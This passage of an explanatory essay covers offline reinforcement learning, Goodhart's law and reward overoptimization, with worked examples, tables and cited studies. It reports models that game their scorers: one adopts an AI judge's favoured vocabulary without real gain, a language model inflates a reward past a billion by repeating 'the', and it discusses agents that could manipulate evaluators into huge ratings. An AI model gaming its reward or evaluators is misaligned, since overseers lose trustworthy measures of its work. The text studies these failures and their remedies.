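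In the robot experiments, it was the only method that matched or beat the acting agent in every version, and its value estimates stayed stable. It also did much better than an expert that had chosen 30% of its actions at random. Plain imitation did better only when the data came from an expert with no added noise. On Atari, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used a simpler rule that excludes an action if its estimated probability in the data is less than a set fraction of the most likely action's. This matched or beat a version of the data-collecting policy without its random moves. They describe the result as close to robust imitation and say that only matching that policy is often unsatisfactory.

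This approach is weak because it measures how common an action is, not how uncertain its value is. An excellent action that makes up 0.1% of 10 million records has 10,000 records, enough for a good estimate, but the rule may exclude it. The rule also allows a common action with very noisy rewards. If the model of the data wrongly treats an untried action as likely, the rule won't stop the agent from choosing it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that the data are especially hard to model when they come from several sources.

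Their own method doesn't model the data and lowers the estimates during training instead. It adds a penalty to the training objective: a constant α times the difference between the average estimate for actions the current policy prefers and the average estimate for recorded actions. With a table of values, this lowers each action's estimate by

α × (its probability under the policy / its share of the data − 1).

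The method therefore lowers the estimate most for an action that the policy takes far more often than it appears in the data. In the standard version, the policy takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate. Applied to A, B and C with α = 0.01, the method lowers the estimate for C from 13 to 10.8 and leaves the estimate for B at 12.0, so a greedy agent takes B. With α = 0.001, the estimate for C falls only to 12.4, and the agent still takes C.

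Even the larger α leaves C overestimated by 111. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's average estimated value in each state is no higher than its true value, but only if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly. Individual actions may still be overestimated. The α required depends on how noisy the data are, which is not known exactly. A very large α keeps the policy close to the data, because the method is equivalent to maximizing the estimated return minus a penalty for departing from the data.

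The table shows some of their results on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. A score of 100 roughly corresponds to expert performance. SAC is an ordinary actor-critic method with no safeguard, and BEAR keeps the policy close to the data.

| Data | SAC | Imitation | BEAR | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, expert | −0.3 | 125.7 | 106.1 | 153.9 |
| Running robot, expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 108.2 | 104.8 |
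| Walking robot, random and expert mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 91.1 |
| Hopping robot, random | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, "cloned" data | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

SAC learned nothing useful from expert data, even though simply copying the same data gave a score above 100. This confirms the earlier imitation experiment. Conservative Q-learning helped most with mixed data, where the agent has to separate good actions from bad ones. It added little when all the data were random, and it did worse than copying on the pen task. In the Atari game Q*bert, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012 with 1% of a DQN agent's data, while the best other method scored 384. With 10% of the data, other methods did slightly better in Seaquest and Asterix.

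An ensemble trains several networks on the same data and measures uncertainty by how much their estimates differ. The agent either takes the lowest estimate or subtracts an amount that grows with the spread. BEAR penalizes the variance across its networks in addition to keeping the policy close to the data. As with TD3's two critics, this doesn't help if the networks all make the same mistake. In the example of the pushing robot, every straight line fitted to the records gives an estimate of 10 for a force of 10. The spread is zero, so nothing is subtracted, even though the error is 30.

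Kumar and colleagues checked this by comparing estimated values with the returns that the trained policies actually earned. On three tasks, their method's average estimates were below the true values. BEAR's estimates tended to be too high, and so did the lowest estimate from an ensemble, at several ensemble sizes. Kumar and colleagues explain that offline learning needs much more accurate measures of uncertainty than exploration does. They were comparing their own method with its rivals in 2020, so the results don't show that all ensembles fail, but they do show that adding networks is not a reliable fix.

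### Learning from human comparisons

The same problem arises when the reward is learned from data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where a pessimistic policy succeeds, even with unlimited comparisons. Their example has four possible responses and n comparisons. One feature lowers a response's true reward by 1, and another raises it by 0.1.

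| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 | none |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them many times measures its reward accurately. Only one comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives evidence about the first feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the worse of those two responses 27% of the time. When that happens, the best-fitting reward model gives the first feature a positive reward, and the greedy policy picks response 1 or 2, which loses at least 1. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

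They choose their pessimistic policy by scoring each policy with the lowest reward it gets from any reward model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. Responses 1 and 2 score badly because the reward for the first feature is so uncertain. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in the second feature, so its advantage over response 3 is well measured. The pessimistic policy's loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

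The data support response 4 best, even though it never appears in them. Coverage thus depends on how much information the data contain about an action's features, as well as on whether the action occurs. This holds because the reward is linear in known features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so the allowance also has to apply to the difference from some reference response. They suggest using the features that are most common in the data. For large models, where the exact method may be impractical, they argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy has a similar effect. (A language model can also apply pessimism when it chooses among finished responses, which a later section covers.)

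### What limits offline learning now

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) tested how the performance of different algorithms changed with the amount of data. It found that the main limits were often how the algorithm turned value estimates into a policy and how well that policy generalized when the agent used it, so better value estimates may not be what offline agents need most. The paper recommends training the policy along the gradient of the value estimates and continuing to adjust it with those estimates at test time. If more data can be collected, it recommends collecting data with high coverage.

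*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) suggests that long tasks limit how much existing methods gain from more data. On difficult tasks, with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, many of these methods still stopped improving far below the maximum score. Methods that shortened the horizon improved much more as the data grew, and the paper's own method, SHARSA, did best.

One possible reason, based on the earlier bounds, is that errors accumulate across updates. If every update adds an error of up to δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. If each update covers ten steps, the discount per update is γ¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the total is at most about 10.5δ, assuming the longer updates are as accurate as the short ones. If this explanation is right, long horizons cause problems partly by increasing value errors, so the finding is consistent with the case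 for better value estimates. The finding also suggests that more data of the same kind will not be enough on long tasks.

Shortening the horizon can discard information needed to identify the optimal policy. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this and describes three ways it happens. The paper does not establish for which tasks and datasets shortening the horizon is safe.

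Conservative methods tend to set values too low, which makes an agent reject good actions. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Kim and Oh address this by combining pessimism with updates that use several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. They prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that produced the data and comes close to the optimum, and it clearly outperformed single-step methods on D4RL.

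## Does optimization seek out the places where the estimate is most wrong?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, combined it with the optimizer's curse and named the result Goodhart's curse. He argues that even if people give an AI system a proxy for their values that is right on average, a system searching hard for a high proxy score will tend to choose options that the proxy scores too high, even without intending to. A more powerful system searches more options, so it should find smaller flaws and exploit them more fully.

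The argument runs together three claims:

- Optimization raises the average error of what the system chooses.
- Optimization finds the largest error.
- Optimization lowers the true value.

The optimizer's curse doesn't establish all of this. An option chosen using unbiased estimates turns out worse than its estimate on average, but it can still be the best one available. Each of the three claims is true only under certain conditions, which can be stated exactly with some short algebra.

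### How the averages change

An output's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. We can optimize gradually by multiplying the base policy's probability of each output by exp(βU), then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. With β = 0 this gives the base policy, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring output. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same rule for language models. The resulting policy exactly maximizes the average score minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base policy, a common objective in training on human feedback.

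With p for the base probability, the average of any quantity f under the new policy is

E[f] = Σ p f exp(βU) / Σ p exp(βU).

Its rate of change as β increases is E[fU] − E[f]E[U], which is the covariance of f and U. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.) Setting f to X and then to V gives

rate of change of average error = Var(X) + Cov(X, V),

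rate of change of average true value = Var(V) + Cov(X, V).

The variances and the covariance are computed under the current policy, so they change as optimization proceeds. The two rates add up to Var(U), which cannot be negative, so the average score never falls. Whenever it rises, the average error, the average true value, or both must rise too.

If errors are unrelated to true value, both rise. The system overestimates its outputs more and more, and the outputs keep getting better.

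The average error falls if Cov(X, V) is below −Var(X). This happens when a proxy ranks outputs well but understates how much they differ. Suppose all the true values are positive and the proxy scores every output at half its true value. The best outputs have the most negative errors, so optimization lowers the average error while raising the true value.

For the true value to fall, Cov(X, V) must be below −Var(V). The magnitude of a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the errors must vary more than the true values do across the policy's current outputs. The overestimates must also be concentrated on the worse outputs, so large errors scattered at random are not enough.

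Independence gives a stronger guarantee than zero covariance. If X and V are independent under the base policy, multiplying by exp(βU) = exp(βV) × exp(βX) reweights each separately and leaves them independent, so the true value doesn't fall at any β. The gain can still shrink to almost nothing if the errors have heavy tails, as the next section explains. If X and V only have zero covariance at the start, the covariance can become negative as β increases, and the true value can then fall.

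*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which the score rose without any measured gain in quality. A revised prompt raised the share of a model's rationales that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because the model adopted the judge's favored vocabulary. The model was no more precise at identifying defects. The error therefore increased a great deal, but these figures don't show that the true value fell.

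### A rare bad output with the highest score

Gans gives an example in which the true value ends up far lower. A language model has three possible outputs. Its reward is a weighted sum of true quality (60%) and a spurious feature (40%), and output 3 has that feature in full.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
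| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Gans calculates that the average true quality starts at 0.743, rises at first, and then falls toward 0.4 as optimization increases without limit.

| β | Chance of output 3 | Average reward | Average true quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | −0.191 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | −0.230 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | −0.243 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −0.160 |
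| 300 | 94% | 0.639 | 0.429 | +0.210 |

In this example, the policy at first mostly replaces output 2 with output 1, which is better but more underestimated by the reward. At β = 0, Var(V) is 0.0245, Var(X) is 0.0101 and Cov(X, V) is −0.0148. The true value therefore initially rises by about 0.0097 per unit of β and the average error falls by about 0.0047, the opposite of what Goodhart's curse predicts.

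By β = 29, output 2 has almost disappeared, and further optimization mainly replaces output 1 with output 3. This takes a lot of optimization because output 3's reward is only 0.02 higher, but each replacement lowers the true quality by 0.5. Between β = 29 and β = 300, the reward rises by 0.02 while the true quality falls by 0.43.

Best-of-n gives a similar pattern. The true quality peaks at 0.844 with four draws and is down to 0.47 with 100. (Researchers have measured curves of this shape in real language models, which a later section covers.)

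### The highest score and the largest error

An agent that picks the output with the highest score may not pick the one with the largest error, because, as Wahi explains, the true value also varies between outputs. If the reward for output 3 were 0.03 lower, at 0.61 instead of 0.64, its error would be 0.21, still by far the largest of the three. But the greedy choice would now be output 1, which has the lowest error, and unlimited optimization would lead to the best quality of the three, 0.9, instead of the worst, 0.4.

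There is, however, a limit on how far the chosen error can be from the largest. Let g be the output with the highest score and h the one with the largest error. Since g scores at least as high as h,

V(g) + X(g) ≥ V(h) + X(h),

and so

X(h) − X(g) ≤ V(g) − V(h) ≤ R,

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest true values. The error on the greedy choice is therefore within R of the largest error. In the modified example, the two errors differ by 0.49 and R is 0.5, so the limit is nearly reached.

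This makes the claim about the largest error nearly true when errors are much larger than the real differences in value. Suppose legitimate scores in a video game run from 0 to 100, and a bug can add a million points. If a player maximizes the score, the error in that score must be at least 999,900. But if scores and true values both span the interval from 0 to 1, no error can exceed 1 and R is also 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

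The title question can only be about overestimates, because a greedy agent will usually pass over an option whose value is greatly underestimated, even if that is where the estimate is most wrong.

Yudkowsky applies his argument to remedies too. Any correction to the proxy contains its own errors, and he expects a powerful optimizer to find them. The algebra supports part of this. If a cautious agent subtracts an allowance w from each score, the new score is V + (X − w), and all the results above hold with X − w in place of X. The agent then selects for errors that exceed their allowances. But optimization doesn't necessarily magnify every flaw. If the correction leaves no error larger than ε in either direction, the earlier limit of 2ε on regret still holds, no matter how many options the agent searches. It is difficult to keep the errors that small over a very large set of options, including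 ones that nobody has thought of.

Allowances for uncertainty also stop helping when an agent becomes certain about a goal that its designers specified wrongly. Once the chess program that earns rewards for captures can predict captures perfectly, any allowance based on its uncertainty shrinks to zero, and the program still plays for the wrong goal.

### When harder optimization always pays

If V and X are jointly normal under the base policy, the average true value of the outputs with a score of u is

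E[V | U = u] = m + [Cov(U, V)/Var(U)] × (u − k),

where m is the average true value and k the average score. This is a straight line. As long as scores and true values are positively correlated, a higher score always means a higher expected value, however extreme the score.

Gradual optimization gives the same result. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(βU) moves its center but leaves its variances and covariances unchanged, so the average true value is

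m + β[Var(V) + Cov(X, V)].

If the true value rises at the start, it goes on rising at the same rate forever. It never peaks and then falls.

When the errors are independent of the true values, the slope of the line is the factor by which Smith and Winkler's remedy shrinks an estimate. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, the slope is 0.1. On average, an output that scores 10 points above the mean is then worth only 1 point more than the mean, and the other 9 points are error. The highest-scoring output is still the best choice. As the agent optimizes harder, the overestimate grows without limit, but the expected true value of its choice does not fall.

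The gain equals ρτ√(2 × KL), where ρ is the correlation between scores and true values, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and KL is the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. Doubling the gain therefore requires four times the KL divergence.

An overoptimized proxy that does harm must therefore differ from this picture in some way. Gans's example differs because its worst output is rare and has the highest score.

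### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which have quite different consequences for true value.

In the **regressional** case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. Their simple model uses normally distributed noise. If the goal is also normally distributed and independent of the noise, the formula above applies and the true value keeps rising.

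In an **extremal** failure, the proxy works in ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones. Sometimes the model is too simple. A low-degree polynomial may fit the observed data well because the terms it leaves out are tiny there, but those terms become large further out. In other cases the relationship changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is exactly right at low altitude fails higher up. The robot that had seen only gentle pushes made the same kind of mistake when it chose a force that breaks the object. In terms of the earlier formula, Var(V) + Cov(X, V) is positive under the base policy and turns negative as the policy moves away from it.

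In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy doesn't affect the goal. Students with high grades have usually learned more, so a college can get better students by admitting them, but a teacher who changes the grades doesn't make anyone learn more. Acting can also change a relationship that people understood correctly. Someone may use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but many windmills together slow the wind.

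In the adversarial case, other people respond to the proxy. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The number of dead cobras might have been a fair measure of progress until the reward made it inaccurate. Even without a reward, someone who knows which measure a regulator will use can arrange for the options that score well to serve other ends too. For example, suppliers who know that a buyer overrates glossy proposals may put their worst terms in the glossiest ones.

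Only an adversary looks for errors on purpose. A system that merely maximizes a score has no representation of the error and no preference for it. It may still end up at a large error if the conditions on covariances and ranges hold, and a clever opponent can create those conditions where they would not have arisen by chance. Adversarial failures are therefore worse than the other kinds for a given average error.

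### Distance from the base policy

Extremal failures suggest that a policy becomes more dangerous the further it moves from the base policy, because we can infer less about its outputs from the data. Many methods penalize KL divergence for this reason. Wahi shows that distance alone isn't enough to rank policies or optimization methods by how much they exploit errors.

The counterexample has three outputs, each with a true value of 0. The proxy scores the second output 1 and the others 0. The base policy chooses each output a third of the time, so the proxy's average error under that policy is 0.333.

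| Policy | Probabilities | KL divergence from the base | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near | 33.3%, 40%, 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The far policy has moved about 20 times as far, but it moved away from the overestimated output. The near policy moved toward it.

True value is the same everywhere in this example, so neither policy does any harm. Wahi's other illustration has five outputs and two proxies, and the base policy has an average true value of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare outputs. Optimizing it by the exp(βU) rule raises the average true value to 0.67, at a KL divergence of about 1.15, and then the true value starts to fall. The other proxy gives a score of 0.9 to a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time. The covariance of score and true value is negative from the start, so a small amount of optimization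 already lowers the true value. Even a restricted method meant to resemble a change of prompt reduces it to 0.04, at a KL divergence of 0.44.

Distance does provide an upper limit. If the errors all lie in an interval of width M, Wahi notes that the average error can differ from the base policy's by at most

M × √(KL/2).

For the near policy, with M = 1, the limit is 0.08 and the actual change is 0.07. For actions A, B and C in the earlier example, where the errors ranged from 0 to 113, a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 11.3. Always choosing C gives a limit of 210, which is useless because no error is above 113. So a tight KL constraint protects against errors of moderate size, but the limit is of little use for a policy that has moved far, and it doesn't cover errors the base policy already makes.

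Wahi gives one condition that ranks methods. If one method can produce every policy that another can, the first method's largest possible average error is at least as high. The errors that occur in practice may not follow this ranking, because a search over the larger set may never find the policy with the worst error, while a search over the smaller set may find a bad one quickly.

### Whether an agent has to search for the highest rating

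The argument also assumes that a capable agent picks the plan that some evaluator rates highest. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) denies that intelligence requires this. He agrees that an agent which maximizes a rating over all possible plans will go badly wrong, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length and some of them would fool any evaluator that people could build. If the evaluator is a simulated group of humans, for example, some sequence of actions will confuse or manipulate them into giving it a huge rating. Turner concludes that people should not build agents that work this way.

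*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about her rating of his behavior, or one who cares about working hard. If the first child is clever enough, she needs a way of rating him that no imaginable plan can exploit. The second child has no reason to look for plans that fool his mother or himself.

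Turner thinks an agent that wants to make diamonds would be in the second child's position. If it can reason about its own thinking, it can predict that a search through every possible plan would return one that only appears to produce diamonds. It avoids that kind of search because such a plan would get it few diamonds. On this view, the agent's values guide the search and are not its target. They can be rough and incomplete, just as a person can care about candy without a perfect definition of it. Turner accepts that some optimizer's curse remains, but he expects the errors from it to be small. He says he usually considers at most three plans.

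The number of plans an agent considers can matter a great deal when the dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one plan in a million would completely fool the agent. If it considers three plans, it has a three in a million chance of finding such a plan. If it considers a million, the chance is 63%. Considering only three plans therefore makes each decision safer, but over a million decisions the agent still has a 95% chance of finding at least one plan that fools it.

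One reader of the essays pointed out that an agent still picks the plan that looks best among those it has not ruled out. People consider few plans, yet they fall for scams, cults and harmful ideologies. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to think as much as one, and would then encounter dangerous ideas about as often. Turner replied that people designed many of these ideas to persuade others, but he conceded that dangerous thoughts may be more common than he had assumed.

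His preliminary sketch of a planning agent gives this reply some support. The agent proposes a few changes to its current plan at a time, adopts those it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and stops when it finds no further improvements. This is much safer than searching every plan, because the search depends on which changes the agent tends to think of. But the agent still selects by estimated value, and the selection gets stronger with every round.

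Another objection is that an agent that maximizes its evaluations might outcompete one that doesn't, so the safer agent would lose. Turner thinks the non-maximizer has the advantage, because a maximizer has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Another commenter suggested that practical planners handle uncertainty by choosing higher-rated plans with higher probability instead of always taking the top one. The exp(βU) rule does this, but at β = 300 it still picks Gans's worst output 94% of the time. Choosing probabilistically in this way helps only while β times the difference in ratings is small.

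According to the longest reply, Turner's description is true of young or unreflective agents but will not stay true. As an agent matures, it may study its own impulses, work out what they are for, turn them into an explicit goal and pursue that goal as hard as it can. Errors in the goal would then matter in the way Yudkowsky feared. A defender of Turner's view responded that the impulses would still drive the agent's decisions, including whether to adopt a goal, and that people who grow up with many separate impulses toward kindness rarely give them all up for one principle. Neither side had evidence from AI systems, and the human examples are weak evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself.

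Even if Turner is right about how such agents plan, his argument covers only mistakes that the agent itself would regret. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid fake ones, but if training made it want shiny transparent stones instead, it would have no reason to avoid quartz. Turner acknowledges that a child with bad values would be dangerous. From the designers' point of view, the agent's values are the proxy U and their own are the true value V. Turner adds that a difference in values need not lead to conflict, since a child who likes mocha isn't seeking out ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. He is right, but by the covariance condition, the designers still lose when the plans that best serve the agent's values tend to be bad by the designers' values.

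### Proxies that leave something out

A common kind of proxy, one that counts only some of what matters, reliably produces such a conflict. In a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a state of the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty. The true value depends on all of them, while the proxy counts only some. Raising any feature uses limited resources, and each feature has a minimum. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximizing such a proxy does harm.

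The central theorem is that if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, an optimizer could lower one of those features slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. If both features start at 3, an optimizer can first use the spare resources to raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y, which raises the true value from 6 to almost 6.6. After that, x can increase only if y decreases, and each equal increase in x reduces y by more than the last. When x reaches 4, another small increase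 in x reduces y by about four times as much.

The error, x − (x + y), is −y. It starts at −3 and ends at 0, so optimization does find the largest signed error, but an error of 0 means the proxy is exactly right. In this example the proxy is most accurate where the outcome is worst, and someone who checked its accuracy only at the end would find no error.

If the world had started with both features at 2, the same optimization would have raised the true value from 4 to 4.25, so the theorem alone doesn't prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the states that the resource limit allows and that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set, even if features could fall below their minimums. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy can reduce true value by any amount if the minimum of some omitted feature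 is low enough. Neth objects that the minimum may not be that low, as in the example that starts at 2. He also objects that the condition excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail in such cases.

He proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state with the highest achievable true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best outcome, so regret is always positive.
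- **Actual Balance.** At the start, some omitted feature is above its minimum, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then leaves the world worse off than doing nothing.

Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both hold when the example starts at 3, because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. Only Minimal Balance holds when it starts at 2. If an action counts as unsafe when its value is lower than that of leaving things as they are, Actual Balance is the condition under which full optimization of the proxy is unsafe.

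Neth finds both conditions plausible because the world is usually somewhat well-rounded already. They are easier to accept than Compactness, since Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance only that states can be ranked. But the theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for a measured one. In Neth's example, an academic department maximizes its number of publications and stops caring whether they are significant. If journals reject insignificant papers, the department can't cut significance to the minimum without losing publications, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also describes only the end point of optimization, so it can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins.

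The remedy Neth considers most practical is to optimize a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether the true value is rising or falling, but not how high it is. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may be delayed or have other causes. In Gans's example, the rule would stop optimization near β = 29, but only if someone checked the true quality directly, because the reward is still rising at that point.

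## Which errors matter most: heavy tails and the top of the ranking

When scores and true values are jointly normal, selecting more strongly for high scores always increases the expected true value. In other cases, the result depends largely on how often very large errors occur and which outputs have them.

Suppose an output's true value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and its score is that value plus an error. The error is 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%, regardless of the true value. If a selector keeps only outputs that score at least 1, nearly all of them are good outputs with no error, and their average true value is 0.98. If it keeps only outputs that score at least 50, all of them have the error of 100, so good and bad outputs are equally common and the average true value is 0.

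The first rule keeps 50.5% of outputs, which gives a KL divergence of 0.68 from the base policy. The second keeps 1%, which gives a divergence of 4.6, and erases the first rule's gain. A threshold of 100 would bring the average up to 1, but only because all the large errors are the same size. If even larger errors are always possible and not much rarer, the average might not recover.

### Light and heavy tails

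The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use a standard definition. An error X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(tx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails. Normal and bounded distributions have light tails, as does the exponential distribution, which is the borderline case.

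If a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 4, the chance that it also exceeds 5 is below 1%. For an error whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, that chance is 51%, and if such an error exceeds 40, it has a 93% chance of exceeding 41.

Heavy tails change how a high score is likely to arise. Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of a true value and an error that are independent and have the same distribution. If both are standard normal, a split of 5 and 5 is 72 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. If their densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, 10 and 0 is 3.7 times as likely as 5 and 5. With heavy tails, an extreme score usually comes from one extreme component, and if the error has the heavier tail, that component is almost always the error.

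### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To construct one, choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, scaling down all the others evenly. The favored outputs score more than t, so they add roughly c or more to the average. For large t, the divergence is at most about

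(c/t) × log(1/Pr(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. The table shows the exact divergence when c = 1, a value that raises the average score by 1.0 to 1.5 in every case.

| Threshold t | Tail of 1/x³ | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

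A larger c gives a larger gain, and a high enough threshold still makes the divergence negligible.

If the true value is light-tailed under the base policy, it does not rise with the score. For a given divergence, reweighting outputs by the exponential of their true value raises the average true value the most, and with a light tail this gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. These policies therefore earn enormous rewards but are worth no more than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means that optimization achieves nothing rather than that it causes a disaster.

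The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some policy for choosing the next token. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. But it proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing under a fixed KL penalty, in which case the true value might grow too.

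They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a target. Once a few exploits supply most of the reward, the policy can free up divergence by making those exploits rarer or by lowering the quality of its other responses. Lowering quality loses much less reward, so they expect the true value to end up near where it started.

They also made the error heavy-tailed on purpose and showed that training can then go wrong in this way. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with an error based on how often a response contained the word "the", and adjusted the penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses contained it many times, and the reward passed a billion. Limiting each reward to a fixed range would have prevented this.

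Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy more than KL divergence does for making a few outputs vastly more likely. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to base probability over the new policy's outputs. For the 1/x³ tail in the table, this version rises from 2.4 to 6.9 as the threshold goes from 10 to 1,000, while the KL divergence falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad family of heavy tails.

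The experiments raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which made them heavy-tailed but kept their order. A stronger reward model's score stood in for the true value. That score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off with a Rényi penalty. Raising the scores to a power could not have affected best-of-n, which depends only on their order.

### When light tails are enough

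Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If true values have no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero. The optimal policy follows the exp(βU) rule, where a larger β means a weaker penalty, and independent errors don't affect how that rule reweights the true values.

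This argument holds only if the tails fall faster than every exponential. If the error X has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average of exp(βX) is infinite once β reaches 1, so the problem no longer has an optimal policy. For β below 1, a normally distributed true value with a variance of 1 gains less than 1 on average.

Kwa and colleagues get similar results for a selector that keeps only scores above a threshold t. An output worth v passes if its error exceeds t − v. At a threshold of 10 with standard normal errors, an output worth 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one worth 0. With the 1/x³ tail, it is only 1.37 times as likely, and at a threshold of 100, only 1.03 times. As the threshold rises, selection increasingly favors better outputs when errors are light-tailed. When errors are heavy-tailed, better outputs lose their advantage and the average true value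 returns to that of the base policy. The proof for heavy tails also assumes independence and a true value with a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

One study simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In most cases, the standard deviation of the true value was twice that of the error. With normal errors, the true value of the selected draw kept rising as the number of draws grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws and then declined.

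Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* how best-of-n behaves as n grows, assuming that the true value has an upper limit and the errors are independent. The true value of the selected action approaches that limit if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they have exponential tails, and returns to the base policy's average if they have heavy tails. The decline with heavy tails can start very late. When the errors were heavy-tailed but closely resembled normal ones, the true value was still rising at n = 512.

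### Light tails without independence

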